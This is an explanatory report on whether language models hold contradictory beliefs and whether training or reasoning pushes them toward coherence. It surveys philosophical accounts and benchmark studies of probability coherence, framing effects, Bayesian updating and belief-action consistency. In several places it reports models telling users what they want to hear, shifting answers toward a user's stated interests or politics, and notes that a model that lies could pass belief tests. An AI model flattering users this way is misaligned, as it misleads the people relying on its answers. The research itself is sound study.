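# Contradictory beliefs in language models and the pressure to reconcile them

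## What counts as a contradictory belief in a language model, and what counts as pressure

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a passage is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and the answers one model gives to different people are not always consistent. For example, a chatbot might say no when one user asks whether most healthy adults benefit from a daily multivitamin, but say yes when a second user, who has mentioned that she owns a vitamin shop, asks the same question. Both answers are fluent and confident, but they contradict each other, so at least one is wrong.

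Computer scientists and philosophers want to know how common contradictory beliefs are in language models, and whether anything pushes a model to get rid of them. The second question bears on an old argument in AI safety that capable agents will tend to become more consistent because inconsistency puts an agent at a disadvantage. But it is surprisingly hard to say when a model has contradicted itself.

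### How a model arrives at an answer

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives a simple example of the prediction step. After the words "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a very low one to "banana". The model predicts one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. To write a longer passage, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

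A model's context is the text it has to work with, which consists of the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same from one conversation to the next. An instance is a model together with one particular context. The two vitamin conversations are separate instances, and no information passes between them unless the operator copies notes from one into the other.

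An earlier statement in a conversation can directly affect a later one. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) calculates that when Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, makes a prediction after 100 earlier tokens, it draws on 64,000 separate links back to those tokens, each carrying a signal of 128 numbers. Statements in separate conversations have only the model's weights in common.

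Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The algorithm does this in the same way whether the passage is true or false. Post-training then makes the model write by default as a helpful assistant. In one common method, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The assistant is a persona, meaning a character or speaker the model writes as, and instructions or a long conversation can bring out other personas.

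### What a model's belief might be

"Belief" here means a stable tendency to answer and act as if a claim were true, whether or not the model has subjective experience. Chalmers uses "quasi-belief" similarly in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Researchers measure this tendency in several ways, which can give conflicting results.

The most direct is to take the model's assertions at face value: ask, and read the answer. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, turn this into a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. They put the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of every way of assenting, which gives *as(p)*, and of every way of dissenting, which gives *ds(p)*. The credence is then

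cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If a model puts 0.6 on forms of "yes", 0.2 on forms of "no" and the rest on evasions, its credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The formula is designed not to force the credences in p and in not-p to sum to 1, so that it can be used to detect incoherence. Hofweber and colleagues accept that it measures only revealed belief and would fail for a model that lies.

A second measure is the elicited probability, the number a model gives when asked how likely a claim is. It may not match the credence from the formula, because the model produces an answer like "70%" by the same prediction step as any other text.

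The third option is to treat belief as a hidden state that shows up, with some noise, in everything the model does about a question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single number from a model's responses to many differently worded questions and decisions about one case. They count the model as having a belief to the extent that this number predicts its other responses, which it largely does for the most capable models they tested. Herrmann and Levinstein instead look for the hidden state inside the network. They count a representation as belief-like to the degree that it is accurate on well-settled facts, coherent, uniform across subjects and used in producing the output.

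Because coherence is on that list, a model whose representations conflicted badly enough would have no beliefs, rather than contradictory ones, so the definition excludes the worst cases. Herrmann and Levinstein do say that coherence comes in degrees and that people fall short of it too. They also describe their earlier tests of a probe, a small program that other researchers had trained to tell true statements from false ones by reading a model's internal activity. The probe scored above 80% on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A fault like that could lie in the probe rather than the model. Conflicting answers are also weak evidence of conflicting beliefs until someone has rephrased the questions and asked them several times.

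### Whose belief it is

The vitamin case is one believer contradicting itself if beliefs belong to the weights, but if they belong to instances, it is an ordinary disagreement between two believers, like two doctors giving different advice.

In their review of the candidates, Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects the weights, partly because the same weights produce very different behaviour in different contexts. Chalmers ties quasi-beliefs to the thread of a conversation, which can continue even if the operator switches models midway. Beckmann and Butlin favour the instance, but they also take two persona-based views seriously. On one of these, all the text a given model writes in the same persona belongs to the same mind, even across conversations. On this view, the two vitamin answers would contradict each other if the default assistant gave both, but might not if the shop owner's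 remarks had drawn out a different persona.

The comparison with two doctors is imperfect because instances of one model share the same weights. Smolin and Wilder find that these instances tend to have similar beliefs about a case, although the reasoning each one writes out can lead them to different beliefs. Training changes the weights, so any pressure from training has to act there, whether the believer is the model or a single instance. Reasoning in a conversation changes only the context, so any contradiction it resolves is resolved only in that instance.

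Philosophers sometimes describe a person with contradictory beliefs as something between one confused believer and two separate ones. In *Logic for Equivocators*, David Lewis recalled once thinking that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never believed the impossible combination of all three, because his beliefs were in fragments that guided him in different situations and never all came into play at once. When he put the fragments together, he immediately changed his beliefs and concluded that both the street and the railway run northeast–southwest.

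Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, compares a fragmented mind to an atlas from which a person chooses a map to steer by. He borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which a shrewd chess player gives terrible chess advice, possibly during the same game. One belief state explains the player's moves, and another explains the advice. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, formalize the idea by representing a single mind as a family of credence functions, each tied to a choice condition. The idea is attractive for language models because the weights would be the atlas and the context would determine which map is used.

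Egan warns, however, that a theorist who can divide beliefs into fragments as finely as she likes can fit any behaviour. If every prompt had its own fragment, no pair of answers could count against a model. Norby's *Against fragmentation* goes further and argues that talk of fragments, as philosophers commonly use it, does not refer to anything psychological. Lai's *Fragmentation and the preface paradox* (2025) argues that one can give up the picture of a single unified belief state and still require consistency.

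Unifying beliefs into a single system is not always an improvement. Egan argues that someone who forms beliefs in unreliable ways may do better to keep the doubtful ones separate, so that they don't affect the rest. The same could be true of a model trained on a lot of bad text.

### Four kinds of failure

People use "inconsistent" for several different faults, and a model may have one without the others.

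- Logical contradiction: a model asserts claims that cannot all be true. The plain case is "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Lewis's street and railway show that it can take three claims, any two of which are compatible.
- Probabilistic incoherence: a model's credences break the probability axioms. Hofweber and colleagues mention a 90% chance of rain alongside a 60% chance of no rain. Neither number need be absurd on its own.
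- Mismatch of belief and action: Smolin and Wilder describe a model that puts an event at 60% and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. A bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking above about 33%, and at 60% it gains 0.8 points on average. Refusing it might still reflect caution about risk, so this kind of failure is harder to establish.
- Incoherent preferences: a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No claim about the world is false here, so better knowledge of the facts would not by itself remove the cycle.

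### Coherence pressure and accuracy pressure

Coherence pressure is any process that makes a contradiction less likely because it is a contradiction. In this report, a model "feels" such pressure if a process of this kind operates on it. This usage leaves open whether the model has subjective experience.

Leon Festinger, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), proposed that people feel discomfort when they hold conflicting beliefs or act against their beliefs, and that this discomfort drives them to reduce the conflict. They may change a belief, add another that reconciles the two, or decide that the matter is unimportant. In the best-known experiment, from 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do an hour of tedious work and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. The students who got $1 later rated the work as more enjoyable than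 those who got $20, who had an obvious excuse for the lie. Neither group was paid to change its opinion of the work. Researchers have since tried similar experiments on language models, and a similar shift in a model would count as coherence pressure whether or not the model felt any discomfort.

Pressure to be accurate is easy to mistake for pressure to reconcile contradictory beliefs. Suppose a model answers yes to both "Is 91 prime?" and "Does 91 have a divisor other than 1 and itself?" If developers reward correct answers to each question separately, the first answer changes to no. The contradiction then disappears because two correct answers cannot conflict, even though no part of the training compared them.

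A model could also be wrong on both questions, answering that 91 is prime and that it has no divisors other than 1 and itself. Those answers are consistent. If the developers correct only the first, accuracy pressure has made the model contradict itself. Coherence pressure would either extend the correction to the second answer or work against it.

One good place to look for evidence of such pressure is questions for which nobody has rewarded an answer. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a researcher can check a model's credences against each other without knowing which is right. If a model gives each a 70% probability, and the two probabilities later sum to 100% although no one has trained it on stars, rewards for correct answers about stars cannot be the reason. Researchers could also teach a model one new claim and see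 whether its credences in conflicting claims change. A shift from contradictory wrong answers to consistent wrong answers would also suggest such pressure.

None of these tests is conclusive. A model that assigns 50% probability to every claim it has no information about will pass the star test without any pressure. Rewarding a model for correct answers to thousands of paired questions might also teach it a general habit of treating a claim and its negation as opposites, which would extend to claims about the stars. That habit would have come from accuracy pressure, but once learned it responds to contradiction itself, so it seems right to count it as coherence pressure from then on.

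### Whether models ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether a language model can fail to be coherent, as a person with contradictory beliefs does when they are irrational, or whether it is more like a toaster, which is arational because the standards of rationality do not apply to it.

Their answer depends on training. A false belief is defective, whereas someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake. The internal states of a purely pretrained model function to predict text, so on this account a false state still does its job if it predicts well. The text itself is full of contradictions, so requiring coherence would conflict with the task. People are different because the world they learn from contains no contradictions. Post-training can change this for models. If developers select a model's states partly for truthful output, truth becomes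 part of the states' function, and the norms of coherence then apply to them.

For credences, they rely on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model has credence 0.7 in p and 0.6 in not-p. Its inaccuracy is the sum of the squared distances between each credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. That comes to 0.45 if p is true and 0.65 if p is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which sum to 1, score 0.405 and 0.605, so they are more accurate either way. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate in this way whatever the facts are, so anything that aims at accuracy ought to be coherent.

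Critics could object to the argument in two ways. First, post-training may not select for truth. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters reward what they take to be true, and Herrmann and Levinstein describe post-training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. If training selects for pleasing the user, the shop owner's yes was a success. Second, Herrmann and Levinstein think it a mistake to infer how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they track the truth at least some of the time, and a pretrained model might do the same as a means to predicting text. Hofweber and colleagues can reply that a true representation would then be merely useful to the model, whereas a belief has to be held to the standard of truth itself.

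Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only what a model's credences ought to be. Joyce's theorem guarantees that a better pair of credences exists, but not that any training process will find it. Hofweber and colleagues add that it is hard to test whether the norms have any effect, because a contradiction in a post-trained model could be either a lapse of rationality or an accurate reflection of contradictory training text. They conclude that researchers could tell the two apart only by pretraining a model on text whose coherence they control.

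## How often answers given in separate conversations contradict each other

One yes and one no are not enough to show that the chatbot in the vitamin example holds two conflicting beliefs. Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt might have produced the opposite answer on a second try.

A researcher could ask the question in five wordings, twenty times each with the remark about the vitamin shop and twenty times each without it. If about half the answers are yes whatever the prompt, the contradiction came from random sampling, and the model has no settled answer. If the answer depends on whether the researcher writes "benefit from" or "gain anything from", but not on the remark, the cause is sensitivity to wording. If the answer is no in almost every wording without the remark and yes in almost every wording with it, the two contexts disagree in a stable way.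 Only this last result shows a contradictory belief in the strong sense, because a belief is a stable tendency.

### Answers that ought to fit together

To look for contradictions, researchers ask related questions in separate conversations and compare the answers with what probability theory requires.

| Questions | Coherent answers | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| A claim in two wordings | P(A) = P(A′) | 0.7 and 0.6, a miss of 0.1 |
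| A claim and its negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.7 and 0.5 sum to 1.2, a miss of 0.2 |
| Three alternatives, exactly one of them true | P(A) + P(B) + P(C) = 1 | 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 sum to 1.2, a miss of 0.2 |
| A claim and another that it entails | P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.30 and 0.25, a miss of 0.05 |

Nested events are a case of entailment. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses forecasting questions such as whether a new Spider-Man film will score 95% or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Any film that scores at least 95% also scores at least 90%, so a model should never assign a higher probability to the first outcome than to the second. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) had already found incoherent probability judgments in language models, but Filbry and colleagues point out that this was only in toy settings with two events.

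In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran tests like these on 160 items, each with three possible labels. Most items were pairs of sentences, and the model had to judge whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Li and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized language model that anyone can download. They turned off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning.

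The sum of Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. For Qwen, the average difference was 0.293 when Li and colleagues calculated the probabilities from the chances of "yes" and "no" as the next token, which is essentially the formula that Hofweber and colleagues proposed for a credence. On average, Qwen gave 0.11 to the statement that the first sentence implied the second, and only 0.42 to the statement that it did not. When Qwen instead wrote its probabilities out, the average difference fell to 0.122, and the sums tended to be above 1 rather than below it. So some of the incoherence comes from how researchers extract a credence, and may not be in the model's beliefs.

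Random sampling explains little of Jev's incoherence. Li and colleagues sent it every question twice and calculated that the differences between the two answers would make a coherent model miss by only 0.013. Wording is harder to rule out as a cause. With only three labels, "the label is not X" means the same as "the label is Y or Z", yet Jev's probabilities for the two differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its miss on negation.

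*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that no model satisfied four constraints on its conditional credences in more than 0.206% of cases on any subject. However, the test allowed an error of only a hundred-millionth, a standard people would also fail, so the size of a violation is more informative than its existence.

### Contradictions that survive rewording

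Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated unstable answers from stable contradictions in seven recent models. The test relies on the law of total probability, by which the probability of a claim equals its probability in each possible situation, weighted by how likely each situation is:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z).

Here z might be whether a news source is careful or careless, which the model has to infer from the source's past reports. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the source being careful. It also assigns the source's latest claim a 0.9 probability of being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. These answers imply that the claim is true with a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If the model gives 0.80 when asked about the claim directly in another conversation, its answers contradict each other by 6 percentage points. Potash measures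 this gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which makes it 0.34.

Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings. If the gaps come out as +0.3, −0.3 and 0, they average to nothing, and the model is merely unstable. If all three are +0.3, rewording does not remove the contradiction. To estimate the persistent part, Potash averages each question's gap over its three wordings and subtracts the noise that an average of three still contains:

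(persistent gap)² = average of (mean gap)² − σ²/3,

where σ² is the variance between wordings. All the figures below are in log-odds, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Average gap | Noise between wordings (σ) | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 [0.02, 0.13] |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 [0.00, 0.14] |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 [0.10, 0.40] |
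| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 [0.00, 0.32] |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 [0.10, 0.40] |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 [0.00, 0.25] |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 [0.15, 0.48] |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are close to coherent, with average gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and faster relative of Opus, contradicts itself most. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same average gap, but Gemini's contradictions persist, whereas GLM's are mostly instability that averaging several answers would reduce. (The persistent gap can exceed the average one, as DeepSeek's does, because squaring gives extra weight to a few large misses.)

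Reasoning length does not seem to explain how coherent a model's answers are. DeepSeek wrote about 16,900 tokens of reasoning per answer, and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 400. The type of question mattered more. All seven models were nearly coherent when the records included every number and the claim had only one part. Contradictions grew when the records contained phrases such as "most sources are careful" and the claim had several linked parts. Haiku's average gap reached 0.80 on those questions. DeepSeek also had persistent contradictions on some questions that included every number.

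Accuracy cannot fully explain GPT-6.1 Sol's coherence. Its direct answers missed the correct probability by 0.34 log-odds on average, about four times the gap between its own answers, so its mistakes were largely consistent with one another. Coherence pressure might be part of the explanation, but answers can also agree without it. If a model answers the direct question by working through the same steps, and interprets "usually" as 80% every time, its answers will match whether or not 80% is right.

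Potash used one answer per question in each wording, so the noise figure combines variation from random sampling with variation from wording. Li and colleagues repeated each question without rewording it, so they could measure the variation from sampling but not from wording. Asking each question in several wordings, and repeating each wording in every context, can separate both kinds of variation from a stable disagreement.

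### Stable answers and connected beliefs

Another approach leaves the question alone and changes what comes before it. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a sentence on the same topic, but with no bearing on the answer, in front of each question. For example, a remark about tourists visiting a castle preceded an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collected 30 answers to the original question and 30 with added sentences, and defined cross-contextual consistency, or C3, as

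C3 = 1 − D(original answers, answers with added sentences),

where D is a distance between the two sets of answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a model gives the right answer, 22, in 27 of 30 original trials and in 18 of 30 with added sentences, and makes the same mistake in all the others. A simple choice of D is the share of answers that would have to change for the sets to match. Here that is 9 out of 30, or 0.3, so C3 is 0.7. Because both sets contain many samples, ordinary randomness does not by itself lower the score much.

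Unstable answers were more often wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, a correct answer had a higher C3 score than an incorrect one 82% of the time. The figure was 79% for a score based on repeating the same prompt and 77% for one based on paraphrases. Wu and colleagues suspect that the paraphrase score does worse partly because the model that writes the paraphrases sometimes changes the meaning. On high-school statistics questions, newer models had higher C3 scores, but even the strongest ones tested were not perfectly stable. For some questions, a model gave the same wrong answer in every context.

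If a sentence about tourists is enough to change a model's answer, the model probably had no settled belief, so a low C3 score is not evidence of contradictory beliefs in the strong sense. Giving the same answer each time a question is repeated does not show a settled belief either, because the model may still answer differently in another context.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. For instance, the model named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but stopped doing so when the context showed other AI agents agreeing on Jacob Palis.

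Changing an answer after several others disagree may be a reasonable response to evidence. Xu and colleagues therefore also used context that was true but irrelevant. For example, if the right answer was Newton, the added text might contain correct facts about Leibniz, which would not be a reason to switch to Leibniz.

They suspected that a belief is sturdier when the model also knows related facts, which they call its neighbours. For Viana, these would include other facts about his career. Their measure of neighbour consistency is

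S = p* × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p* is the share of correct answers to the main question and the other terms are the shares for its m neighbours. A model that is always right about Viana's post, but right 90% and 40% of the time on two neighbouring questions, scores 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

Under simulated social pressure, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the best-connected 35% of facts and by 28.8 points on the worst-connected 35%. In a version trained to reason before answering, it fell by 11.3 and 22.6 points. Xu and colleagues tested only facts that each model had answered correctly every time, so misleading context seems to change connected beliefs less easily than isolated ones. But the connectedness score counts correct answers, so a model with consistent but mistaken beliefs about Viana's career would score low. The score reflects how much a model knows that is related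 to a fact more than whether its beliefs agree.

### Opposed framings of one issue

Opinions are harder to test than facts because there may be no correct answer, but two opinions can still conflict. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a pair of questions: whether men and women should have the same rights, and whether men should have more rights than women. A model that says yes to both contradicts itself, perhaps only because it tends to agree with whatever the question suggests.

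The political vocabulary in a question can affect the answer more subtly. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote each question in two versions, for example one about "undocumented migrants" and one about "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models with downloadable weights and in 4.2% for the three closed models. Answers tended to move towards the side whose vocabulary the question used, by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, whereas random sampling would have moved them in both directions.

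Telling the models that the user was liberal or conservative also moved them towards that user's politics, much as the shop owner's remark did in the vitamin example. These results come closer to stable disagreement between contexts, although Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the paired terms do not always mean exactly the same. The comparison between open and closed models also does not isolate the effect of capability, because their developers train them differently.

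The largest test of opposed framings is Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, with about 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from controversial sections of Wikipedia. One prompt might ask a model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers overall, and the other why it believes they are a necessary part of economic development. Another language model compares the two responses and scores them from −2, for complete disagreement, to 2, for complete agreement. Refusing both prompts counts as 2, and refusing one counts as 0. The overall score is

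consistency = 25 × (average score + 2),

which runs from 0 to 100. If a model agrees with itself completely on four issues out of ten and contradicts itself completely on the other six, its average is −0.4 and its consistency is 40.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 and GPT-5-chat scored 19. A base model, which has had no post-training, scored 7 because it argued for whichever side the prompt named. Refusals raised some of the scores. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored highest, at 69, but refused both prompts in 15% of pairs and one of them in another 30%. Sonnet 4 scored almost the same but refused both in only about 2%.

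More capable models were not reliably more consistent. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 27, GPT-4 scored 24 and GPT-5-chat did worse than both. Reasoning before answering raised the largest Qwen3 model's score from 43 to 57 but made no difference to Sonnet 4's. The gap between Claude and GPT models of similar ability suggests developers' choices in post-training affect consistency more than capability does.

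A low score probably doesn't show that a model has contradictory beliefs. Gupta and colleagues tell the model what it believes and ask it to explain why, so a model that complies may be arguing an assigned side, like a student in a debating exercise. Their test measures how readily a model goes along with an assigned view. To learn whether it holds both views, they would also need to ask neutral questions about the same issues in each context.

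### Updating on new evidence

Credences can also conflict over time, if a model changes its mind by the wrong amount. Bayes' theorem fixes the right amount. When evidence x bears on two hypotheses, the new odds between them should equal the old odds multiplied by how much likelier x is on one hypothesis than on the other:

P(c₁ given x) / P(c₂ given x) = [P(x given c₁) / P(x given c₂)] × [P(c₁) / P(c₂)].

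Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this with short passages about topics such as a speaker's favourite novelist. In one instance they measured how likely the model thought Jane Austen was to be the favourite, compared with Shakespeare. In another they measured this again after adding a remark that the speaker liked social observers. In further instances they measured how likely an Austen reader and a Shakespeare reader each were to make that remark. If the model treats the remark as four times as likely to come from an Austen reader as from a Shakespeare reader, the odds on Austen should rise fourfold, for example from 1:2 to 2:1.

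The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, over 6,460 such cases, between the logarithm of the change a model makes and the logarithm of the change implied by its own probabilities. It was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model, with 0.14 billion parameters, and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with almost 15 billion. Across all the models, the coefficient correlated strongly with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906). None of the models had any post-training, so they had not been rewarded for being good assistants or for consistency.

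However, a correlation can be high even when the errors are large. A model that always moved its log-odds half as far as it should would get a perfect coefficient of 1, and every model that Imran and colleagues tested moved too little. The slope between required and actual changes was 0.48 at best, where 1 would be correct. An earlier study found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and Imran and colleagues think this may be because it measured the size of errors instead of a correlation. The trend they found may not extend to the largest models, since they tested none above 15 billion parameters.

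Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violated Bayes' theorem when they answered without reasoning, while modern reasoning models could calculate the exact result if the problem supplied the starting probabilities. This shows that reasoning models can do the calculation, but they might not apply it to their own credences across separate conversations.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, tested those credences directly. They asked models for their starting credences in four hypotheses and for how likely the evidence would be if each were true, multiplied the two, and compared the result with the credences the models reached after seeing the evidence. They call the difference the information processing gap. There was almost no gap with some ways of having a model take in evidence, but with others the model appeared to rely on a learned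 rule of thumb.

The rule of thumb often performed better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities describe the world poorly, so exact reasoning from them carries their errors into the answer. This is compatible with Joyce's theorem, which does not identify which credences to change. Forcing the final answer to agree with a bad starting credence removes the contradiction but can make the answer worse.

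## Whether stated beliefs match decisions

The probabilities a model reports could obey every rule of probability theory and still have no influence on what it does. If a man always says there is a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain, and always leaves his umbrella at home, his stated probabilities are coherent, but it is doubtful that he believes them. So researchers also compare the probabilities a model reports with the choices it makes.

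### Bets against a stated probability

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured confidence by comparing the probabilities of "T" and "F" as the next token after a true-or-false question, by asking the model to state a probability, and, for some questions, by sampling 100 answers and counting how many agreed with the model's default answer.

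They used 767 patient records from a diabetes dataset to check how models update these probabilities. For each patient, they calculated the probability of diabetes that Bayes' theorem required and compared it with the one the model reported. Models that updated more consistently also tended to be more accurate and better calibrated. (A model is well calibrated if the events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.)

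Betting gave a different result. Pal and colleagues took 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that all opened after the models' training data ended. In one conversation they measured a model's confidence that something would happen, such as OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic having revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. In another they gave the model $100 and the market's probability, 45.4% in this case, and told it to bet according to its own estimate.

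The right side of a bet depends on the market's probability. A model that puts an event at 40% should bet on it if the market says 25%, because the payout treats the event as rarer than the model thinks it is. How much to bet depends on the goal. To maximise expected money, the model should stake everything. To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, a model with probability p facing a lower market probability m should stake

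(p − m) / (1 − m)

of its capital. At 55.4% against the market's 45.4%, that is $18.30 out of $100.

Most of the models could calculate the right bet. When Pal and colleagues offered bets on a fair coin at a market probability of 25% or 75%, GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount, and only Gemma 2 9B chose the wrong side. On the Metaculus questions, however, no model chose the side implied by its own confidence more than 79% of the time. This held for every betting goal, and whether confidence was measured from token probabilities or a stated number. The GPT models chose the wrong side more than half the time. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the right amount than a bet of zero would have been.

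Models mostly bet on the same side under both goals, so something stable seems to have guided their bets, but it was not the confidence that Pal and colleagues had measured. They suggest that their measures may not capture the confidence a model acts on, or that a model may have no fixed confidence.

The experiment's design suggests another explanation. The model saw the market's probability only when it had to bet. If it then adopted the market's view, it had no reason to prefer either side, but the prompt still required a bet. One prompt printed by Pal and colleagues also includes a single worked example, which ends in a bet on "yes". Some of the mismatch may therefore come from the model holding different beliefs in the two contexts, rather than failing to act on a belief.

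A simpler test gave models trivia questions and a search tool they could use if unsure of an answer. Models generally searched more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate, and close to zero for some combinations of model and measure. Pal and colleagues found a similarly loose relationship when users challenged a model's answers.

Neither accuracy nor calibration reliably predicted which of the seven models would bet consistently. The correlation between accuracy and betting consistency ranged from 0.11 to 0.64, depending on the goal and the measure of confidence, and the correlation for calibration ranged from −0.46 to 0.25. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.64 could be chance. There is also good reason not to expect calibration to predict consistency, because it measures how well a model's probabilities match what happens in the world, not how the model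 acts on them. For example, a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated and still choose every bet by tossing a coin.

### Decisions that contain more information than the report

Pal and colleagues had to tell each model what to maximise. A model pursuing some other goal might seem to bet against its beliefs even when it was acting on them sensibly. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a test that works whatever the model is trying to achieve.

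Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it. In a separate conversation about each patient, the model diagnoses heart disease in 40 of the 100. If 20 of those 40 have the disease, but only 10 of the other 60 do, the diagnoses have partly separated the ill from the healthy. An agent that believed 30% about every patient could only choose whom to diagnose at random, which would not separate them. The model must therefore have used information that was not reflected in its reports, even though the reports were perfectly calibrated.

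The general condition is that once the reported probability p is known, the model's action should reveal nothing more about the outcome:

P(ill given p and action) = P(ill given p).

Yamin and colleagues prove that this condition holds for any agent whose chance of taking each action depends on the patient only through its belief about the illness, including agents that make random mistakes or dislike risk. If a model's reports and actions violate the condition, no such agent could hold the reported probabilities as its true beliefs.

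The proof assumes that the value of an action depends only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. A model reluctant to diagnose young patients for reasons unrelated to their risk could fail the test, because young people are also less often ill. Yamin and colleagues accept this limitation because, without the assumption, any behaviour would look rational, since the agent might value doing what it did for each patient.

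Their other condition is that beliefs should guide actions. As the reported probability of illness rises, the model should shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. This rules out a model that reports random probabilities and acts at random, which would meet the first condition.

Yamin and colleagues tried both tests on structural heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The first two tasks used real patient data, and the children's cases came from statistical models built by a specialist. For each patient, a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The choices generally shifted in the right direction as the reported probability rose, with one clear violation in 16 combinations of model and task. But all 16 failed the first test. The table shows how much adding the model's action to its reported probability reduced the error in predicting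 who was ill. The reduction would be zero if the reported probability reflected everything the model acted on.

| Model | Average over four tasks | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 14.6% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is fair as an average, but on heart disease DeepSeek R1 did worse than Llama.

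A model that passed both tests would behave like some rational agent with the reported beliefs, but it might not hold them, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass. Passing also wouldn't show that the probabilities cohere with one another. Yamin and colleagues, like Potash, tested whether the probabilities obeyed the law of total probability, and the models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

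### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single hidden number underlies all of a model's answers about a case, using 500 cases in each of three domains. Depending on the domain, the unknown was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a particular player in a transcript of the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average response.

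Each model answered 16 questions about every case. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as one of five ranges and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease, and the remaining 12 presented four decision problems in three framings each. Here is one of the four, as it applied to kidney disease:

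| Framing | What the model was told |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% |
| Bet | Accepting gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not |
| Error cost | Missing a case is twice as costly as screening a healthy patient |

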